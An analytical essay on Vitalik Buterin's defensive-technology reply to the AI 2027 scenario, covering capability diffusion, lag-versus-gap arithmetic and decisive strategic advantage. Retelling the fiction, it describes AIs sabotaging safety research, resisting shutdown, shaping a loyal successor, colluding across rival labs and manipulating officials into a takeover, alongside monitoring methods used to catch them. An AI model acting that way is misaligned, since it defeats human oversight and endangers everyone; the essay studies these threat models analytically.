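# Capability diffusion and the single leading AI in defensive replies to AI 2027

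## AI 2027 and the reply from defensive technology

*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over the work of AI research and improve faster than anyone can supervise them. In one of its two endings, an AI kills humanity in 2030.

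Most critics of AI 2027 disputed its dates. In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain, accepted the dates for the sake of argument and asked why one AI in the scenario becomes almost all-powerful while everyone else stays roughly as weak as in 2025. If new abilities spread to other companies, other states and models that anyone can download, a hostile leading AI would face defenders with tools nearly as good as its own. Kokotajlo replied point by point, and others joined the discussion.

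### The basic terms

The AI systems discussed here are very large artificial neural networks. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called model weights, until the output is good. A network can have trillions of weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model and train it further. In *AI 2027*, the file for one system is about three terabytes. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the downloaded copies. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. *AI 2027* defines superintelligence as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

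A misaligned AI is one that comes out of training with goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Developers can write down how a model ought to behave (OpenBrain's document is called the Spec) and train the model towards it, but with present methods they can't look inside the model to confirm that the training worked. A misaligned AI need not be hostile. OpenBrain's Agent-3 is misaligned because it tries to do what looks good to its makers rather than what is good, but it does not plot against them. Its successor does, which the scenario calls adversarial misalignment. Buterin and his critics have this kind of AI in mind when they argue about a misaligned leader.

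### The story up to October 2027

In the scenario, OpenBrain invests early in AI that speeds up AI research, and AI 2027 measures the speedup with a multiplier. At a multiplier of three, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one month as it would have made in three months without AI. The multiplier covers only algorithms. The supply of chips grows at its usual pace, so overall progress speeds up less. In June 2027, algorithmic progress is ten times as fast, but overall progress is only about five times as fast.

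In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. It is nearly as good as the best human engineers at designing and running experiments, and it trains almost continuously. OpenBrain keeps it in-house, but in February Chinese spies steal its weights for DeepCent, China's leading AI company, which still remains behind OpenBrain. Agent-3 follows in March and is better than human programmers at the coding that AI research requires. Agent-4 arrives in September, and a single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed and so makes a year's algorithmic progress every week.

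Agent-4 is the first adversarially misaligned system in the AI 2027 scenario. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks, but rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. AI 2027 summarizes the resulting drives as continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. Agent-4 has almost no concern for people. It has no reason to break out of its datacentre, because OpenBrain is about to let it design the next model, which it intends to make loyal to itself.

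OpenBrain finds signs of this but no proof. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as though it had been subtly sabotaging the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect a lot of thinking about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. In October, with DeepCent two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

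### Two endings

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, a superintelligence whose only purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains its position largely through extremely skilled office politics and lobbying. It gives officials the best advice they have ever had, and they come to depend on it. *AI 2027* dates the last plausible chance of human control to December 2027.

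DeepCent's own system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned too, and it recognises what Agent-5 is up to because it would do the same. The two AIs agree to work together against the humans. Each persuades its own government that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and the arms race that follows gives both AIs factories and robots. In 2029 they propose a peace deal under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that designed it, though the public believes it will look after both America and China, and it has no rival. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

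The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* starts from the same meeting, but the vote goes six to four the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, a model that reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4, so DeepCent catches up. The President responds by merging the five trailing American companies into OpenBrain and giving it most of their computing power. By April 2028 OpenBrain has built Safer-4, which is superintelligent and, as far as its makers can tell, aligned. DeepCent-2 is still misaligned, and Safer-4 makes a deal that gives it a share of the resources of space. A treaty-enforcing AI called Consensus-1 also appears in this ending, but Buterin and his critics discuss the Consensus-1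 from the race ending.

AI 2027 says plainly that its second ending, the slowdown, is not a recommendation. That ending leaves ten to twenty executives and officials in control of the most powerful technology ever built, and things go well because they happen to use it decently. Humanity survives a hostile superintelligence in this ending because a stronger one is on the human side. In both endings, humanity's fate depends on the goals of the most capable AI.

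### How firm a forecast it was

The title has misled people. In a note added in November 2025, *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the year its authors considered most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (their mode), and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, so at publication the authors thought it more likely than not that artificial general intelligence would not arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland's median for the first big milestone, an AI that can do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, was 2030. A revision in July 2025 pushed the model's median back by another year and a half.

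AI 2027 describes its scenario as less certain after the end of 2026, and says that progress from research engineer to superhuman could be about five times slower or faster than depicted. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Kokotajlo later told Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that each step was his group's best guess at the most likely continuation. A long series of such guesses can still be unlikely as a whole. Buterin's objection doesn't depend on this timeline, though he and Kokotajlo both think it gets stronger the later superintelligence arrives.

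### Defensive acceleration

Buterin had already set out a programme before the scenario appeared, in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It first argues that technology is a great good and that delaying it does harm, then that AI differs from other technology and calls for unusual care. It goes on to propose a programme called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, as in e/acc, the slogan of people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Differential means choosing which technologies to speed up. Buterin wants technologies that protect people, and that no central authority has to run, to advance ahead of those that help an attacker.

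Buterin explained this thinking in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that produces a podcast. In his picture, accelerationists see a single road with a bright castle at the end and a bear behind them, so the only mistake is to go slowly. Pessimists see a dark castle ahead and think it is safer to stop. Buterin sees a bear behind and a fork in the road ahead, so both standing still and running without looking are dangerous.

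He takes two dangers from AI seriously, and these matter more for the later argument. The first is that an AI outside human control kills everyone, which he gave a probability of 8 or 9 percent at the time. The second is that people try to prevent this by putting all the power into a single organisation, and so create a world government that nobody can escape. Much of d/acc makes sense as a search for protection against the first danger that doesn't bring on the second.

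People on both sides of a bitter quarrel read the essay. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credited it with combining ideas that people usually treat as opposed, and Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, set up a programme for companies working on defensive technology. Buterin developed the theme in a November 2024 talk, *The d/acc Vision*, and in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He gave the talk at a one-day summit that covered defence against disease, computer security, decentralised AI, and "public epistemics", roughly the tools that help a population work out what is true.

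### Buterin's reply, and who is arguing

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies this programme to the race ending. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he grants the fast timeline for the sake of argument and leaves aside whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. He disputes that only the leader grows powerful. He points out that the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in 2030 people die of engineered disease as if medicine had not advanced. If the leading AI can cover the prairies with factories, he argues, the second-best AI can at least fit buildings with air filters and sensors. He makes similar cases for computer security and for resistance to manipulation. He doesn't promise that people would win such a war, but he thinks a good chance that the attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it. On this view, policy can raise or lower the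 leader's ability to wipe out everyone else, and building one dominant AI in the hope that it turns out well raises it.

Buterin's main opponents are the people who wrote the scenario, who work together as the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, Lifland a forecaster with a strong record, Larsen a former safety researcher who founded a policy centre, Dean a computer science student at Harvard when the scenario appeared, and Alexander a well-known blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable. The group has since moved some way towards the world Buterin has in mind. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind.

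Kokotajlo replied to Buterin directly on the forum LessWrong, where he posted a link to Buterin's essay the day after it appeared. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) shows that the two agree on several points. Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about building a single AI hegemon and accepts that hostility to open models carries risks. Buterin still wants superintelligence to come more slowly and will not support frontier development merely because it is open. They disagree about the leading AI, which Kokotajlo thinks must be aligned whatever defences surround it, even if misalignment in weaker AIs may be tolerable.

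Three other people commented in that thread. Abram Demski objected that in the scenario every defensive technology would itself come from AI, and all the best AIs would be working together against the people asking for it. Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate and share the gains. Tom Davidson was more hopeful than Kokotajlo because he doubted that a six-month lag matters much when factories and robots take years to build.

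The two camps also lean towards different remedies. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan, which Larsen explained to the outlet, for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The plan would stretch development that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade. Several companies in several countries would advance together, so the plan doesn't call for a hegemon either. It relies on governments to hold the leaders back, whereas Buterin puts much of his effort into strengthening everyone else, though he would also welcome a treaty on advanced hardware.

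Strengthening everyone else raises two worries. Buterin described the first in an interview with 80,000 Hours a year before his reply: if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The second worry is misuse, which the scenario illustrates. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best model, and an outside tester retrains it on public data about biological weapons. The retrained model is alarmingly good at guiding amateurs in making them. The danger stays contained in the scenario because the weights are on OpenBrain's servers, but a policy of spreading capability would eventually make weights like those available to everyone. These worries raise the questions of whether spreading capability removes the danger of one dominant misaligned AI and what new risks it creates.

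## What the reply needs to be true

Buterin's complaint that only the leader in *AI 2027* grows powerful rests on an infographic in the scenario. It shows cures for cancer and ageing and mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) by 2029, and lists nanobots among the emerging technologies of 2030. People with medicine that good should be much harder to kill with a virus than people were in 2025.

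### The argument in steps

*My response to AI 2027* takes up biological weapons, hacking and persuasion one at a time. With the unstated premises filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. By 2030, AI has made technology far more powerful in general, in medicine and manufacturing as well as in weapons.
2. The leader doesn't have this power to itself. Other companies, states or cities have AIs that are only somewhat weaker.
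3. A somewhat weaker AI can protect people about as fast as the leader can prepare to attack them.
4. People are free to use that protection. The leader doesn't control local security forces, can't disable the defences by hacking them, and hasn't persuaded everyone that defence is pointless.
5. An attempt to wipe out humanity would therefore have a high chance of failing at least in part.
6. A leading AI that already holds a powerful position won't make an attempt that is likely to fail in part.

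Conclusion: a misaligned leading AI need not mean the end of humanity, and whether it does depends partly on how capable everyone else is.

People can take a medicine without controlling the AI that invented it, so the cures in the infographic show that technology has advanced, but not that anyone besides the leader can advance it. Kokotajlo sees no contradiction because he imagines OpenBrain and DeepCent absorbing or crushing their rivals during 2028, so that nearly all the new technology comes from their AIs.

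Tom Davidson thought people might get some defences from the leading AI. OpenBrain's staff don't want to die, so they could ask their AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up a separate list. A great idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence of sabotage, which the staff could then train against. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could run many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it, and the staff would never agree on whether this was sabotage or a difference of opinion. Davidson himself doubted that OpenBrain would go to so much trouble. So the argument seems to need a second AI that the leader doesn't control.

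Buterin argues that a second AI could be considerably weaker than the leader and still equip buildings with sensors, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps by 2030, because that is a much smaller job than covering the prairies with factories. Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly rival that prepared carefully could block any particular weapon in time. But the attacker picks the weapon, and a stronger AI may think of one that the defenders overlooked. Buterin's argument also works only if the second-strongest AI wants to install the filters and somebody lets it.

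Equipment only helps if people can use it, and Buterin names three preconditions for that. One is that physical security, including protection against disease and drones, is in the hands of local authorities, human or AI, that aren't all controlled by Consensus-1. He thinks this could go either way. Some countries have centralised police and others don't, and governments could get lazy and all depend on one supplier, such as the American software company Palantir. Lukas Finnveden doubted that police AIs could hold out against a national military, but suggested that a government might want several companies to supply its military AI, in which case different units would run on different systems.

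Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack every other country's defences and disable them simultaneously. Buterin expects software security to favour defenders eventually. In late 2026, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, he wrote that the world needs as long as possible to review old code and formally verify new code (prove mathematically that it works as intended) before the most powerful cyberattacks arrive. This condition could therefore fail in 2027 but hold ten years later.

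The remaining precondition is that Consensus-1 doesn't control the supply of information so thoroughly that nobody wants to bother with defence. Buterin suggests that if everything important happens within one election cycle, as in *AI 2027*, it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and some programmers to have good tools for spotting manipulation. But if this precondition fails, local control of security can fail too. In the race ending, officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice, and an AI that governments trust can gain control of their security forces without hacking anything.

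How much the argument achieves also depends on what counts as success. Kokotajlo agrees that the three preconditions could prevent a sudden strike that kills nearly everyone, but he doesn't think they would keep Consensus-1 from winning a war. Even if France's power grid withstood a superintelligent hacker, France would still have to beat a huge force of robots and drones from U.S. and Chinese factories.

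Buterin's argument relies on deterring the leader rather than defeating it, and deterrence depends on what the leader has to lose. Suppose the leader values a successful attack at W, a failed attack at F, and not attacking at S. It does better by attacking only if its chance of success is greater than (S − F)/(W − F). With W = 100, S = 80 and F = 0, it needs a better than 80% chance, so even patchy defences might deter it. But if the leader expects people to shut it down soon, S might be only 10, and then any chance above 10% makes the attack worthwhile. Buterin has in mind a leader content with its position, and a misaligned AI that fears discovery would be much harder to deter.

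### What "many AIs" can mean

People who want AI to be widespread often combine several claims. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Ramez Naam, 2026) argues that competition among several companies with closed models already makes a monopoly less likely, that open-weight models add to this effect, and that developers should check their AIs using other developers' AIs. The competition argument requires only that there are several companies. Cross-checking also requires AIs that are good enough to catch each other's faults and different enough not to share them. Buterin's argument requires more than these conditions.

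*AI 2027* already gives OpenBrain five American competitors as well as DeepCent, but they don't save anyone in the race ending. A follower that is years behind can't do what Buterin wants, so at least one follower has to reach each level of capability soon after the leader.

A follower can be close in time and still have very little power. A rival whose best model is one month behind OpenBrain's might have a hundredth of its computing power. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, so the rival could run perhaps 3,000 copies of a similar model. That might be enough to check one important piece of software, but probably not to guard a country's networks against OpenBrain's 300,000. A similar mismatch already exists between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts American AI computing infrastructure at about ten times China's, and private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion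 in America against $9.3 billion in China. It argues that these advantages haven't produced a durable gap in capability. But even if a Chinese model did as well as an American one on every test, China could run far fewer copies of it.

Power also includes robots, factories and access to government, and an AI can get these from people. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, readers argued about how a few hundred Spaniards had conquered empires of millions in America. Some pointed out that the Spaniards had help from local rebels. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have such help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them. A rival with equally good models could lose to such an AI simply because the generals listen to that AI instead.

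Ten labs could all be close to the leader and have plenty of chips, but train their models in the same way on the same data. Abram Demski raised this problem in the discussion with Kokotajlo. He wrote that even hundreds or thousands of top companies would be using similar methods and data, and that one AI's output in the training data has already made another AI behave like it. If each of the ten models has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and those chances are independent, all ten will be misaligned about once in a thousand cases. If a single shared flaw determines whether they are misaligned, all ten will be misaligned half the time, so ten labs are no safer than one.

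Independent development doesn't make an AI trustworthy. DeepCent-2 comes from a different company in a hostile country and is close behind the leader, yet it sides with Agent-5 because it is misaligned too. People might be able to win DeepCent-2's help by offering it more than Agent-5 does, but then they would be relying on a deal with an AI that doesn't share their goals.

An aligned rival is no use either if no government trusts it. Kokotajlo thinks American leaders wouldn't trust an analyser designed by DeepCent, and that they would be right not to. In his scenario the Chinese company's AI is misaligned, but officials who can't look inside a model would have the same grounds for rejecting an honest one that told them the truth about Agent-5. Eli Lifland commented that whether people can evaluate alignment by 2028 seems more important than whether they can build an aligned human-level AI.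 For Buterin's argument to work, a trustworthy AI has to exist, and people with authority have to recognise it as trustworthy and use it for defence.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other things sufficient to "achieve complete world domination". Whoever has one could set up what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state with such an advantage could take international relations from what political scientists call anarchy to hierarchy.

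Saying that an AI has a decisive advantage is a much stronger claim than saying it is ahead or extremely capable. Grace describes a case in which all the copies of one AI can together do more than the rest of humanity, but different people and organisations control the copies, so the AI isn't a single actor and has no decisive advantage. An actor with a decisive advantage might also be too cautious or too ethical to use it. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use it, which doesn't help the case for deterrence.

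Buterin can therefore accept that Agent-5 is and will remain the best AI in the world. He denies that its lead is large enough to defeat everyone else, which depends on what AI everyone else has. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains this with numbered levels of capability. If today's AI is at level 1 and some future AI is at level N, the future AI might overwhelm opponents who still have level 1, but it doesn't follow that it would overwhelm opponents at level N − 1. The paper finds it plausible that no single step up gives a decisive advantage. In these terms, Buterin's complaint is that *AI 2027* sets level N against level 1.

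In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a general reason to expect opponents at level N − 1. He argued that new technologies usually spread worldwide because the inventor gains most by selling them, and that a small group that keeps an invention to itself still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team could steal what it needed, or could aim only to beat the world's militaries. Christiano replied that a thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than those militaries, and that states would be more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company would be to rob the world and get away with it.

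He allowed for an exception. If one resource, such as the capacity for AI research, suddenly became far more important than the rest, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. *AI 2027* describes something close to this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar view, in which AI reaches a point where the leader can hold and extend its advantage indefinitely. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a few months could separate AI of roughly human level from AI that is substantially superhuman. If the steps were that large, a rival at level N − 1 would be a weak opponent.

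It also isn't enough to show that no single AI has a decisive advantage, because two AIs that could each stop the other may have one together. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), Christiano warns of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means a situation in which AI systems are in control as humans are now, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. That could happen with many AIs and no clear leader.

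### Small lag, stable gap and the other conditions

Versions of Buterin's argument are older than *AI 2027*. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) paraphrases the argument that there will always be other AIs only slightly less powerful than the frontrunner, and that coalitions will form to counterbalance it. By a soft takeoff, Kokotajlo meant a transformation like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He argued that a lead of between about four months and three years would probably be decisive during such a takeoff, because much more progress happens in a given time.

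Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway at 3 metres per second squared, one three seconds after the other, the first is about 14 metres ahead when the second starts and about 104 metres ahead ten seconds later, but it is still only three seconds ahead. In the same way, if every company keeps its discoveries secret, a follower's time lag stays fixed while the capability gap grows. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, its lead in ideas still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. He concluded that a company which makes only a small part of the world's progress would struggle to keep a three-year lead.

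In the later stages of *AI 2027* OpenBrain makes most of the progress itself, and it doesn't publish it. At Agent-4's speed, a follower one month behind would lack about four years of algorithmic progress at the pace people manage without AI, and DeepCent's two months come to nearly nine years. Buterin's argument therefore needs both a short lag and a limit on how much the leader gains during it. In full, it needs the following:

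- The lag is small: at least one follower reaches each level of capability soon after the leader.
- The gap is stable: what the leader can do doesn't pull far away from what the follower can do as progress speeds up.
- At least one close rival is trustworthy, has enough chips and access to be useful, and works for people who are defending themselves.
- The AIs don't combine against people, whether by secret agreement or through a merger of the companies that run them.
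- Defence is possible from behind: a weaker AI can protect enough people, for long enough, to make an attack fail or to put the leader off trying.

Some of these conditions can make up for others. If filters and verified software stop almost any attacker, a follower could be a year behind and still be useful. But even a one-month lag may be too long if defence takes an AI nearly as good as the attacker's. A small lag and good filters also help little if every AI near the frontier is working against the people it is supposed to protect.

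## How AI 2027 comes to have one dominant lab

When OpenBrain first appears in *AI 2027*, in late 2025, its competitors are 3–9 months behind. *AI 2027* assumes this range rather than calculating it, and the rest of the story builds on it. A few months later, several publicly released rival models are at least as good as OpenBrain's Agent-0, and one of them is open-weight. So for about the first year, capabilities spread much as Buterin would expect.

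OpenBrain doesn't own most of the chips either. In August 2027 it has 20% of the world's AI computing power, DeepCent has 10%, and the other American companies together have about 50%. China pools its chips, and AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario compares them to those of a single top American lab. OpenBrain's American rivals don't pool theirs, though together they have about two and a half times its computing power. Yet when the committee meets in October to decide about Agent-4, DeepCent is the only competitor it worries about.

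OpenBrain gets far ahead because AI takes over its research, the company stops releasing its best models, and its rivals eventually merge with it or go under.

### AI that does AI research

OpenBrain decides early to concentrate on AI that is good at AI research, and in early 2026 its algorithms already improve 50% faster than they would without AI. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the much larger speedups that follow, starting from a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the company's best programmer thirty times faster and is cheap enough to run in large numbers.

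They estimate that such a system would make the coding part of research about a hundred times faster. But researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next, and the coder doesn't help much with those. They therefore estimate that algorithmic progress as a whole would be only 5 times faster (the scenario itself uses 4). They estimate a speedup of 25 for an AI that matches the best human researcher at everything and is similarly fast and cheap, 250 for an AI researcher vastly better than any human, and 2,000 for full superintelligence. Above 25 or so, faster work no longer helps much because the chips are busy with experiments, so further gains have to come from choosing better experiments than any person would.

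Kokotajlo and Lifland date each step by first estimating how long people would need to make it without AI and with a fixed stock of chips. They then run a simulation in which AI increasingly speeds up the work. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, they think people would need about four years to get from one to the other. As the speedup rises from 5-fold to 25-fold, those four years shrink to about four months. The next two steps would take people 19 years and 95 years, but in the scenario they take about three months and one month.

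The ranges around these numbers are very wide. For the 19-year step, the 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but the interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The forecast also isn't an independent check on the story. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said the forecast influenced how far apart the milestones are but mainly explained the group's reasoning. Making the takeoff in the story twice as fast or slow would have meant a lot of rewriting.

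A follower gets a speedup similar to OpenBrain's once it builds its own superhuman coder, but the feedback loop makes being late a bigger disadvantage.

### From a time lag to a capability gap

Let C(t) be the leader's capability at time t, measured in years of ordinary algorithmic progress, meaning the progress people would make in a year without AI. A follower with a time lag L has today what the leader had at t − L. The capability gap between them is

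C(t) − C(t − L).

If the leader has been moving at a steady m times the ordinary speed, the gap is simply m × L. With some of the scenario's own speeds, this gives:

| Leader's speed | One month behind | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 times (January 2027) | 3 months | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 10 times (June 2027) | 10 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
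| 25 times (August 2027) | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50 times (September 2027) | 4.2 years | 12.5 years | 25 years |

The bottom row overstates the gap in September, because OpenBrain has only just reached that speed. It works at 4 times the ordinary speed from March, 10 times from June, 25 times in August and 50 times in September. If each speed lasts until the next one given, the six months from April to September contain 4 + 4 + 10 + 10 + 25 + 50 = 103 months of ordinary progress. At the end of September, a company six months behind therefore lacks a little under nine years of ordinary progress, rather than 25. A company three months behind lacks about seven years, and one a month behind lacks about four.

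Progress in September alone accounts for almost half of the capability gap between the leader and a lab six months behind. Halving that lab's lag to three months would narrow the gap by only a year and a half of progress. During an acceleration like this one, a rival has to be within weeks of the leader to be close in capability.

In August and September, DeepCent stays two months behind OpenBrain, but the gap in research progress grows. In August, DeepCent's AI speeds up its research tenfold, the speedup OpenBrain had reached in June. On the same assumption as before, DeepCent is behind by about three years of ordinary progress at the end of August and by more than six years a month later.

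A follower's lag stays constant only if the follower moves as fast now as the leader did at the same level. If the follower's speed is f and the leader's speed at that level was g, the lag changes at a rate of 1 − f/g. DeepCent in August has f = g = 10, so its lag stays constant. A company with only human researchers at that stage would have f = 1, and its lag would grow by 0.9 months every month. If a follower had more chips or already knew which ideas worked, it could move faster than the leader had, and its lag would shrink.

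### What the sum leaves out

The speeds in the table are for algorithms alone, and AI speeds up overall progress only about half as much. A three-month lag equal to twelve and a half years of algorithmic progress is therefore equal to a little over six years of overall AI progress, which is still a large gap.

A year of ordinary progress also achieves less as research gets harder. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates, twelve years is three times as long as human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, but too short for the next step, which would take them 19 years. A twelve-year gap could therefore mean a completely different kind of AI or one that is better at the same things, depending on the stage of research.

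Progress may eventually reach a limit. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, halves every year. With a hundredfold speedup, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before there was little left to gain. If we add a follower thirty days behind and assume ten halvings are possible, the leader would complete them in 36.5 days, when the follower would be about eight years of ordinary progress behind. The leader would then stall, and the follower would catch up thirty days later.

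The leader can stay ahead if it has found a different approach with more room for improvement. OpenBrain more or less has, since Agent-4 is close to exhausting its kind of design and Agent-5 is arguably a new kind. So a follower might get several chances to catch up, or the leader might always move on first. AI 2027 assumes something closer to the second.

Leaks also shorten a follower's lag, because a company that hears how a breakthrough works doesn't have to rediscover it. Many of OpenBrain's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and in May 2027 its staff still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. Published research shortens the lag in much the same way in Kokotajlo's correction to his 2019 post on soft takeoff.

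The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had argued about much the same question in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could take one project from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful before others could copy it. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate improvements, made by groups that trade with and learn from each other. He expected the whole economy to speed up as a result, as it had after the invention of farming and again with industry.

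*AI 2027* is closer to Hanson's picture until the end of 2026 and closer to Yudkowsky's after that. The change comes at about the time OpenBrain stops sharing. Unlike the small basement project in Yudkowsky's picture, however, OpenBrain has a fifth of the world's AI chips.

### Keeping the best model in-house

Through 2026, OpenBrain behaves like an ordinary technology company. When competitors match Agent-0, it releases Agent-1, and when they seem to be catching up again, it releases a version ten times cheaper. Rivals can pay to use these models for their own research, so selling access gives them some of OpenBrain's advantage.

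That ends with Agent-2 in January 2027. The safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, which gives OpenBrain a justification for withholding it. OpenBrain would also rather use the model for research than sell it, and further training is still improving it. Only a small group of staff and officials, including some spies, know what it can do. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the British government's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only a public release as deployment, so the institute doesn't see the new models either.

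By July the trailing American companies have released models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. Their released models are therefore about six months behind OpenBrain's internal ones. But Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that a few months often pass between a company's internal results and a release. If the trailing companies also hold models back, their best ones may be less than six months behind.

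OpenBrain responds to its competitors by releasing Agent-3-mini, which is far better than anything they offer. It can take their customers without releasing its best research model. The government also helps OpenBrain keep its ideas secret. Staff need security clearances, and in August wiretaps on OpenBrain employees expose the last Chinese spy.

OpenBrain can probably do all this only because it is already ahead. Secrecy widens a lead, but a company that holds back its best model gives up revenue and attention, and it may be unwilling to do that if a competitor is about to release something just as good. When AI Futures Project rewrote the scenario with two rivals a month behind, the executives who wanted to release won the argument.

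### Mergers and failing rivals

In July the trailing companies also ask the government for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but it is too late because the President is already on OpenBrain's side. A month later the White House has a plan in case China threatens the American lead. The President could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to take the trailing companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain.

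In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act to merge OpenBrain with the five trailing companies, which raises its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The merger goes smoothly because the rivals' chief executives accept token payments and don't sue, in return for a place in the merged company's leadership.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the plan would be a political and legal nightmare if these executives resisted. *AI 2027 Response* argues that the scenario is mainly a race between OpenBrain and DeepCent and overlooks companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose political influence would make nationalisation much harder. Executives who spent July lobbying against OpenBrain would also have to change their minds by November.

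The merger doesn't make OpenBrain dominant straight away. It now has five times DeepCent's computing power, and American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project. Even so, in February 2028 OpenBrain's AI speeds up research by a factor of 200, and DeepCent's by a factor of 150. OpenBrain's progress is slowed by then by its choice of a safer design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power. But in the scenario's numbers, chips alone don't quickly restore a lead that the company has given up.

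Kokotajlo suggested that, in the race ending, the first superintelligences could use political manoeuvring to bring about a merger, or drive rival companies out of business with superior products. Neither would look like an attack, because a company with a much better product often ruins its competitors, and a government worried about China might welcome a merger for its own reasons. The failing companies' datacentres would still be valuable, and OpenBrain would be an obvious buyer.

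People have more control over mergers than over the other things that make OpenBrain dominant, because governments can block mergers or decline to order them. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson took Buterin's argument as a reason not to centralise AI development in one project. If the rivals stay in business, how far they are behind OpenBrain matters a lot.

### Six months or three

Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead would probably be too much for the defenders. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, even during the intelligence explosion. Six months seemed fine to Davidson, given how long it would take to build the factories and robots and carry out the takeover.

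The scenario's dates give Davidson some support. OpenBrain has superintelligence in December 2027, and the attack comes in mid-2030. A rival that stayed six months behind would reach superintelligence in June 2028 and have about two years before the attack to install air filters and secure software.

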